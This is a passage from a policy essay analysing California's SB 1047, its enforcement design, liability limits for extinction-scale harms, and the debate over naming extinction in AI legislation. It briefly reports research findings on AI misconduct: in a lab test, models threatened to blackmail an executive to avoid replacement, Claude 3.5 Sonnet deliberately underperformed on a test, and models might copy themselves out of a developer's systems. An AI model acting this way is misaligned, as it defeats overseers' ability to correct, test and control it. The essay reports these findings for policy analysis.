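The campaign made it hard to keep calling AI-assisted cyberattacks science fiction. But stealing data is easier than causing a blackout that costs $500 million, and the campaign is not evidence that AI will cause human extinction, which would depend on much more than hacking skill.

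Wiener seldom mentioned models that commit crimes on their own, but there is now some evidence on that too. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. Some models that learned the firm planned to replace them threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled the plan. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case outside the laboratory. Blackmailing one executive would fall far below the bill's threshold for a critical harm, but it is the kind of behaviour the autonomous-crime clause was meant to cover.

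The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out. Researchers can test a cyberattack on a mock computer network, but they can't safely test a whole biological attack because they would have to make the weapon.

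## Can a law built around mass-casualty harms guard against extinction?

SB 1047's definition of critical harm was broad enough to include extinction. But nobody would be left after an extinction to sue or fine a developer, so the bill could have helped prevent one only through rules that applied before any harm occurred.

### Rules before the harm, remedies after it

Most of the developer's duties came before the model's release. The bill required the developer to secure the model, write a safety plan and build a way to shut the model down before training began, then to test the model and add safeguards before releasing it. Outsiders would have learned of problems through yearly audits, incident reports due within 72 hours and protected whistleblowers.

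The ban on dangerous models also applied before release. The June version of the bill banned only commercial or public use, but the California Legislature's final text banned every use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company could not, for example, have used a dangerous model to write the company's own software. This matters for loss of control because a model could escape from a company's computers without ever going on sale. A model might also escape during training or testing, which the ban did not cover, but the developer had to have security and shutdown measures in place by then.

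The financial remedies mostly came after harm. The Attorney General could claim damages for harm that had already happened. Silencing or punishing a whistleblower could bring a penalty under California's Labor Code even if nobody had been hurt. The state could fine a developer for other violations only if they had injured someone, damaged or taken property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. It could fine a dishonest auditor, or a cloud company that failed to check its customers, without showing any of these.

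A court could issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before or after a harm occurred. Injunctions were the Attorney General's main tool against a developer that had broken the rules but not yet hurt anyone.

### Anthropic's proposal and the August amendments

The June version would have given the state more power. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the Attorney General could have fined a developer for a violation even if it had caused no harm.

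In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic asked the legislature to replace most of this pre-harm enforcement with "deterrence". Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what went into it. If defects in the plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months on its safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building AI models, the company argued, might easily require the wrong things. Anthropic also said it would hold an AI developer responsible for a terrorist's actions, although courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help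 and a laptop has no such ability.

The letter added that deterrence should appeal to "honest skeptics", who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". That works for a $500 million accident, where a sceptic who is wrong loses money, but a sceptic who is wrong about extinction endangers everyone else too.

Wiener adopted part of Anthropic's proposal. He said the changes did not reflect "100%" of the company's requests but included "a number of very reasonable amendments", as quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own version.

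| | June 2024 | Anthropic's request, July | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's standard** | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | After a catastrophe, the plan's quality helps decide whether the developer took "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the plan's quality |
| **Fines on developers** | For any violation | Before harm, only for a missing or unused plan, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, except under the whistleblower rules |
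| **Court orders** | Only after harm or under an imminent threat; could include deleting the model | Same limits as for fines; secure storage instead of deletion | No such condition; deletion no longer mentioned |
| **Regulator** | New Frontier Model Division | No new regulator | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a new board |
| **Audits** | Auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | No specific request | Yearly audit with a published report, from 2026 |
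| **Whistleblowers** | Could report violations | Only false statements and breaches of the plan | Could also report dangerous models when nobody had broken a law |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

The change to fines weakened the bill most. Under the June version, the state could have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of training a model for skipping its tests for biological weapons, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The final text allowed such a fine only if harm had occurred or was imminent.

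The state kept more power to act before a catastrophe than some reports suggested. TechCrunch reported in August that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices beforehand, but it could still sue for an injunction. The final text also dropped the earlier condition that there must first be harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic complained that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce "the entire bill" before any harm had occurred.

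Calvin described the change as a simplification. He wrote that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable". He may have made it sound higher than it was. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 case about a hazardous-waste site, the California Supreme Court held that courts should presume that a violation would hurt the public more than an injunction would hurt the defendant, unless the defendant shows otherwise. This presumption applies when a law expressly allows injunctions and the public body seeking one will probably win its case. A developer with no safety plan could therefore have faced an order to write one, and penalties for contempt of court if it refused, but no fine for the months it had gone without one.

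The Attorney General would first have had to notice the problem. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certificates every year, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and described which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency. Calvin lists three of its duties that moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. His list does not include advising the Attorney General or preparing for emergencies, though both would have been useful if a model had escaped its developer's control.

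Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, thought the amendments had changed little. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that the Division "still exists in all but name" and that the new board's guidelines would probably become rules in practice. But thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the guidance was not mandatory. If Ball was right, the amendments weakened the bill's protection against extreme risks less than its supporters feared.

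### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Under "reasonable assurance", a developer had to have good grounds for thinking that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. "Reasonable care" depends on the developer's conduct rather than the result, and a developer meets it by doing what a sensible company would have done in its place. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm.

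The two standards would have led to different results if developers had no reliable way to tell whether a very capable model would stay under control. Under the June wording, a developer arguably could not have given the assurance and would have had to wait. Under the August wording, it could have run the best tests available and argued that no careful company could have done more. Courts would also have considered how its safety plan compared with those of companies with comparable models, so a weak plan might have looked reasonable if the whole industry had weak plans.

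That comparison would not have been decisive, though. Since the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, about tugboats that lacked working radios, American courts have accepted that an entire industry can be careless. The bill also kept its ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful the developer had been.

Brookings pointed out that AI developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill "largely clarifies" an existing duty. But negligence law mostly works through lawsuits by people who have already been harmed. SB 1047 would have let the state enforce the duty before anyone was harmed.

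### A developer worth $50 billion

Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to compensate. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has no insurance and carelessly releases a model that causes $500 million in damage. It can pay the whole sum. If the model instead helps someone start a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage, the developer can pay at most $50 billion, or 0.5 percent of the damage, before it goes bankrupt. The $10 trillion figure is realistic, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. If the model kills everyone, the developer pays nothing, because nobody is left to sue it.

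This also changes which precautions are worth buying for the developer. Suppose it could spend $100 million to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic. That would save society $10 billion on average, a hundred times the cost. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so the precaution would save it only $50 million on average. If it considered only what it might owe in damages, it would skip the precaution.

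The legal incentive disappears when the harm is extinction. The company's managers presumably don't want to die, so they have another reason to be careful. But that reason may not be enough if they think the risk is tiny or that a rival will build the same model anyway.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell of Harvard. In 1984, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell had compared lawsuits with safety rules on four points. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and they usually cost less to run because most of the expense arises only after an accident. Rules have the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would be unlikely to sue.

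Anthropic argued for deterrence mainly because developers know more than the state. That was a good argument in 2024. But no developer could come close to paying for a $10 trillion pandemic, and extinction would also leave no victims alive to sue.

The final text would have let courts hold related companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability, and it would have barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers. These rules would have helped the state collect all of the $50 billion, but not the other $9.95 trillion. The fines also would not have grown with the danger. If the computing power for a model had cost $1 billion, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, whether the developer had risked a blackout or human extinction.

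Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion. The United States faces a similar problem with nuclear power. Reactor owners contribute to an insurance scheme worth roughly $16 billion, and federal law limits their liability beyond that. The government requires a licence to run a reactor and doesn't rely on lawsuits to keep reactors safe. Wiener had rejected licensing for AI models.

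### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, tried to adapt liability law to harms this large in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed making developers pay for harm from especially dangerous AI even when they had not been negligent, and requiring them to carry insurance. His most original proposal was punitive damages after near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A court would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as the damage it had done.

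For example, a model might escape its operators and cause $10 million in damage before someone stops it. Evidence at trial might show that releasing it had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. If releases like this one lead to a small accident about half the time, the court could set punitive damages at $20 billion. Developers that took the same gamble would then pay about $10 billion on average, equal to the expected loss they imposed on everyone else. A company worth $50 billion could pay the $20 billion, so it would have a reason to be careful before any catastrophe happened.

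The proposal would be difficult to apply because a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and small errors in the estimate would change the award enormously. For extinction, the numbers become almost unusable. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify damages of around $100 billion, twice what the developer in the example is worth.

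The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. An award of $20 billion for a $10 million accident would be 2,000 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes taken into account harm that might have happened, and in 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, so Weil's idea isn't hopeless. A legislature could also help by writing near misses into the law.

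SB 1047 would have allowed punitive damages, but under an existing section of California's Civil Code that requires malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that had sincerely underestimated its model's danger would rarely meet that test, whereas Weil would have made it pay punitive damages anyway.

His proposal also depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe. Accidents with AI-designed viruses might well start small. But a model that understood its situation might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case courts would have no smaller case to try first.

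### Disasters with no single event

Some existential catastrophes might never involve anything like a mass-casualty attack. In the 2024 paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system takes over. In an accumulative one, AI slowly weakens society through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms make one another worse until society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

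SB 1047 might have applied to the final shock, if that shock had been a large enough cyberattack. But by then it would have been too late to repair the institutions that had made society vulnerable. Most of the earlier harms would have been too small, or of the wrong kind, to count under the bill.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a process in which even the smaller harms might be hard to find. The authors argue that economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do all this work more cheaply, a government might raise most of its money from automated companies and have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Citizens would also find it harder to object, because a strike or refusal to serve would no longer stop anything.

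No single model would have done anything wrong, so the bill's safety tests and the Attorney General would have found no problem. Preventing this outcome would probably require quite different laws, about taxation, political power or how many decisions governments may hand to machines.

A group could also seize power quickly without killing many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required. It also warns of models with secret loyalties to whoever built them. If the new rulers could never be removed, the coup would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The bill's catch-all clause might have covered an armed coup as a grave harm to public security. Anthropic asked for the clause to be removed because it was vague, but Wiener kept it.

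### How rules against misuse also help with loss of control

Many of the bill's precautions would have worked against both terrorists and AI systems that resist control. If thieves steal a model, they can remove its safeguards, and its developer can no longer shut down every copy. A model that tried to copy itself to outside computers would have to get past many of the defences that guard against theft. But companies give their models access to internal systems for useful work, so security designed to stop outsiders may not be enough to stop a model from copying itself out.

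Testing whether a model can design biological weapons also serves two purposes. An AI system trying to overpower humanity might use a virus, so a model that can't design one has fewer ways to succeed. If the tests showed that a model could, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, whether its main worry was the model or the people using it.

Misuse tests have a weakness, however, because they assume that the model performs as well as it can. In December 2024, the research group Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had deliberately done badly on an arithmetic test. The researchers had let it read documents saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. A model that hid its knowledge of virology in the same way could pass a weapons test while remaining dangerous. SB 1047 did not mention deliberate underperformance,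 but it required reasonable care in testing, so a court might have expected developers to check for it once researchers had published results like these.

Smaller accidents can also give warning of larger ones. Under the bill, a developer whose model ignored its instructions and broke into another company's network would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours, provided the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Other developers could then look for the same fault. The whistleblower rules would also have helped, because they protected employees who reported a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. An earlier draft had protected only reports that a developer was violating its duties.

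Courts could also assess the bill's concrete harms more easily than the risk of extinction. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus, and biologists can argue about the result in court. Experts disagree much more about extinction. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many others thought it less likely. The survey also asked about AI in general, whereas a judge would have to decide whether one particular model posed an unreasonable risk. Courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague for people to know how to obey it.

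### Which weaknesses came from the language?

The bill's wording is why it would have done little about gradual disempowerment. Its duties and enforcement both depended on severe, identifiable harms that a covered model had caused or materially enabled. A bill that named permanent loss of human control as a harm could at least have made developers consider it, although it would still have been unclear how to test for it or which company to blame.

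Bargaining weakened the bill's enforcement. The June version covered much the same weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes as the final text, but it let the state fine developers before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for deterrence because it thought the science of AI safety was too new for detailed rules. In its August letter, it said that such rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, but also warned that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. By the company's own estimates, then, serious misuse could have become possible before detailed rules were in place.

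The language may have made that bargain easier to accept. Anthropic wanted to hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes", which sounds sensible for a blackout but absurd for extinction. If the public debate had been about extinction, Wiener would probably have found it harder to give up fines for developers that skipped their tests. But the definition of critical harm didn't require him to give them up. A bill that named extinction and relied on damages would have had the same problem as SB 1047, because no one would be alive to collect them.

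## Would naming extinction have worked better?

Nate Soares told some of SB 1047's drafters, who were his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was warning about extinction from AI long before ChatGPT. The drafters didn't follow his advice. About nine months after the veto, Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that this had been a mistake.

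### Soares's argument

Soares had wanted the bill to state openly that it addressed a looming danger that scientists and industry leaders had described, and to set rules strong enough to avert it. Adding the word "extinction" and a few more restrictions to the existing text would not have satisfied him.

Soares's main reason was that people notice when a request doesn't fit the concern behind it. An engineer who believed a dam was about to burst and drown a town wouldn't ask the council for an annual report on the dam. If she did, councillors would conclude that the dam was probably fine, or that she wanted something she wasn't admitting to. He thought SB 1047 looked "fishy" in the same way, because people who feared that AI would kill everyone were asking for little more than yearly safety reports.

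Soares thought politicians then took the bill for ordinary industry regulation. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said that it would protect the big technology companies from new competitors. Soares took such remarks as signs that politicians saw a law that might slow a growing industry or protect its leaders, and hadn't understood that anyone was worried about extinction.

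He also feared that leaving out extinction would do damage that outlasted the bill. A legislator who hears worried experts talk only about biological weapons may conclude that nobody serious mentions extinction, and that a few reports would deal with most of the problem. If the same experts warn a year later that everyone is likely to die, the legislator has less reason to believe them.

Soares recalled telling the drafters that naming extinction would make the bill less likely to pass, but would improve the public debate and make the law matter more if it passed. He added that hindsight might have affected this memory.

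Soares's description of the bill was too dismissive. The bill would have banned using or releasing dangerous models, which goes well beyond a reporting rule. Cruz and Vance had no vote on it, and the remarks he quoted were about regulation in general. But for anyone who expected extinction soon, there was a real mismatch between the bill and the danger, which Scott Aaronson's image of tissue paper in front of a tank captures.

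Opponents did suspect hidden motives, which fits Soares's argument, but they didn't all suspect the same one. Some, like Vance, thought AI rules would protect the largest companies from competition. An open warning about extinction might have eased that suspicion. Others, such as writers at Reason, thought the bill's backers were doomers, and naming extinction in the bill would have confirmed their suspicion.

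Legislators had also already seen the word "extinction" in their own committee papers, and the Assembly privacy committee still approved the bill unanimously. The vote suggests that the word alone didn't deter them. But it is weak evidence about how a campaign on extinction would have gone, because members could treat such passages as background and repeat Wiener's milder case in public.

### The replies

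One of the friends who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson from its defeat. This drafter thought SB 1047 was only slightly too controversial, and that watering it down a little more might have saved it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, made a fuller case in the discussion below Soares's post. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Surely not the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against it, he argued, and he thought they had probably persuaded Newsom. He said a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He also thought the actual bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, although it fell well short of what he wanted.

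It is hard to say who a stricter bill would have won over. People who feared extinction, such as Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, were already campaigning for SB 1047. Anthropic, which came round to the bill only after the August amendments, would almost certainly have opposed a stricter version. Soares said he had wanted a differently shaped bill, not just a stricter one, but he didn't name a group that it would have won over.

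The two men also disagreed about why politicians in Washington had become more willing to discuss such dangers by 2025. Shlegeris thought it was almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares gave much of the credit to people who had spent two years bluntly warning congressional offices, and he said the staff he met in the summer of 2023 had already been receptive. He thought experiments in which models cheated or avoided being shut down had helped at least as much as improvements in AI's abilities. If Shlegeris is right, a blunt message would have been received less well in 2024 than it was a year later.

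Another commenter thought that the bill should have been stronger and clearer, but that such a bill was not politically feasible. The commenter concluded that the backers should not have gone ahead at all.

### Why the veto fits both accounts

Only the governor stopped SB 1047, as one would expect if the bill was slightly too controversial. Newsom's signing of a milder law, SB 53, a year later also fits that explanation. But his public worries before the veto were mostly about the AI industry, as Soares would expect from a politician who saw the bill as ordinary industry regulation. Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security was even close to Soares's own objection.

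Soares accepted that the veto wasn't evidence for his view over his friend's. Either view could explain why SB 1047 failed, and the two disagreed about how a different bill, which nobody had introduced, would have fared.

He did suggest that the veto made his advice look better in hindsight, since even a small chance of passing a blunter bill would have been better than a bill that failed. Suppose that in early 2024 the actual bill had a 50 percent chance of becoming law and a blunter one had 20 percent. After the veto, 20 percent looks attractive. But the veto is also evidence that Newsom was harder to persuade than the backers had hoped, so the estimate for the blunter bill should fall too. The backers had to choose before the veto, when the milder bill made more sense if all they wanted was a law.

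### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Zoe Lofgren complained that SB 1047 neglected present harms such as deepfakes. Naming extinction would have strengthened her complaint if talk of extinction makes people care less about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people and did not find it.

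The experiments happened to take place during the fight over the bill. The first, with 3,000 Americans, took place on 1 February 2024, six days before Wiener introduced the bill. The second, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, began on the day the California Senate passed it. The third, with 4,800 Americans, began five days before the Assembly privacy committee's hearing.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

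Participants in the first experiment then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment in 2024 | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
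|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
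| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses at once makes flukes more likely. The usual cut-off is 0.05.

The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, a small change that appeared in both experiments that used the scale. Worries about immediate harm did not fall consistently. The one sizeable drop, in May, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in June. Even after reading about extinction, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. A campaign that named extinction would therefore probably not have made Californians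 care less about immediate harms such as deepfakes.

Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show whether naming extinction would have helped pass a law. Someone who finds a catastrophe slightly more plausible after reading five headlines may still oppose a particular bill, especially after months of hearing that it will ruin start-ups. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, while legislators face lobbyists and elections when they vote. The study also compared extinction with everyday harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, whereas Wiener was choosing between extinction and mass-casualty attacks.

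### Which dangers make people act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to Wiener's choice. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared short messages about AI from a set of 18, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly picked messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This forces people to choose, whereas someone who rates messages one at a time can call them all persuasive.

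Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth out of six.

On this evidence, Wiener's language would have moved more people than Soares's. A message about jobs would have moved even more, but the backers couldn't honestly have used one because SB 1047 did nothing to protect jobs.

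However, the test only ranks messages against each other, so a low-ranked message may still persuade some people and needn't put anyone off. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to dangers that resemble their own experience, but they concede that they have no direct evidence that these habits explain reactions to AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became slightly more concerned after reading about existential threats, so they can't simply have ignored the warning.

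A British trial produced a similar result for extinction. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the social movement research group Social Change Lab, had outlined message experiments in the United States and Britain. In the British trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index seems to measure each topic against the most effective one, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

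A 2026 post on the EA Forum used such findings to argue against opening with extinction. According to the post, people act on harms that are close to them and that they think they can stop, so campaigners should start with those. It argued that the rules a mobilised public might win, such as independent audits and tests before release, would also help against larger dangers. Its evidence included a London march that February by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction. About 300 people came, which the organisers considered a big step forward. In the same period, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

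This comparison is uneven because marching takes far more effort than signing a petition, and people who live near a proposed data centre have an obvious reason to object. It is also unclear how many people who worry about water and electricity bills would demand tests for biological weapons.

A PauseAI organiser who commented on Soares's post had tried a similar approach and abandoned it. The organiser had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to accept the extinction argument, much as people who become vegan for the environment often start to care about animals. The managers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does.

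One organiser's failure doesn't prove much. SB 1047's backers had more success with Hollywood actors and directors, but they were asking for support for one bill, whereas PauseAI wanted people to join a movement to halt the development of advanced AI.

Public enthusiasm also mattered less to SB 1047 than to most campaigns. Nearly every poll had already found more support than opposition, and the legislature passed the bill. The backers lacked the governor's signature, so evidence about politicians is more useful here than evidence about marches and petitions.

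### Politicians who signed a statement on extinction

Soares's evidence about politicians came mostly from private conversations. At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest remark was that future systems might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

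Soares also pointed to the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had endorsed SB 1047, gave only a qualified statement. His is a single case, but he was more guarded about a book on extinction than about a bill on mass-casualty harms.

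People who dislike a book rarely endorse it, so endorsements are a poor guide to general opinion. Soares acknowledged that most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public, whereas legislators who support a bill have to vote for it publicly.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tested public support more directly. It began approaching British parliamentarians in autumn 2024, around the time of Newsom's veto, with no contacts in Parliament. Its *Campaign Statement* opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful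 AI.

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and parliamentary staff to see the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She led the briefings and at times came to believe this prediction. The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign sped up. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

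By 5 May 2026, 125 UK politicians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff recruited them in sixteen months, a rate of about 94 a year, compared with about 45 a year for Zero Hour, a British campaign for a climate and nature bill. Almost half of the politicians the staff met who weren't already supporters went on to sign. Both writers disclosed that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

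So the predictions were wrong, and many politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction. But politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. The signatories made up about 9 percent of the country's parliamentarians.

Signing the statement was also much easier than voting for SB 1047. It imposes no duties on any company, so lobbyists can't object to the cost of audits. It attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and company heads, and in its own words describes a danger to national and global security. A politician could therefore sign it while thinking extinction unlikely, and could truthfully deny being a doomer, as Wiener did.

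When ControlAI's supporters began to write legislation, their language moved closer to SB 1047's. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Its definition of an emergency covers likely large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life. Wiener could have used almost the same list in 2024, and it covers extinction without naming it. Unlike SB 1047, the amendment would also require the government to report on the causes of such emergencies and to consider superintelligent AI among them.

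By July 2026, a request from ControlAI's allies also sounded like Wiener's case. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading a campaign to have AI formally recognised as a national and global security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

Sobel has also introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is much closer to Soares's advice. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament sets aside so little time for them. Its failure would therefore be poor evidence that its blunt language was a mistake.

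### California in 2024

Almost all of this evidence is from after the veto, when politicians' circumstances had changed. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator in the world, the California congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began. State legislators who campaigned on extinction in 2024 would have had almost no colleagues to point to, whereas a British MP who signed in 2026 had more than 100. García Martínez also credits changes outside her campaign. Sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were good enough, and the speed of AI's progress had made the issue feel immediate. Her account supports Shlegeris's view that much of the persuasion came from AI itself.

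Some politicians were evidently ready sooner. The dinner Soares described took place within about three months of the veto, and ControlAI was starting to look for signatures at the same time. Soares's friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the book's endorsements were "slightly" changing their idea of what people in Washington would accept. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been blunter, because a message that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023, when drafting began.

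Californian legislators also had more to lose, because some of the AI companies based in their state were lobbying against the bill. In Britain the industry has concentrated its lobbying on ministers. By lgonza's count, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI's signatures came mostly from backbenchers, who can raise a subject in Parliament but don't decide what the government does.

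ControlAI has since taken the same message to other countries. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and credits this work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These successes are mostly with legislators, and SB 1047's backers had already won over the legislature without campaigning on extinction. They still had to persuade a governor who worried about driving AI companies away, and there is little evidence yet that naming extinction works on politicians in his position.

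## Did later laws keep the same language?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois later adopted almost the same definition of the danger. All three laws define it by casualties, dollar damage and a short list of causes, much as SB 1047 did, and none mentions extinction in its definitions or in developers' main duties. But all three include a model that escapes human control, which SB 1047's definition left out.

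### The definition in four texts

California's later law, SB 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 used "critical harm" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat SB 53's definition nearly word for word.

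| | People | Dollars | Listed causes | Loss of control |
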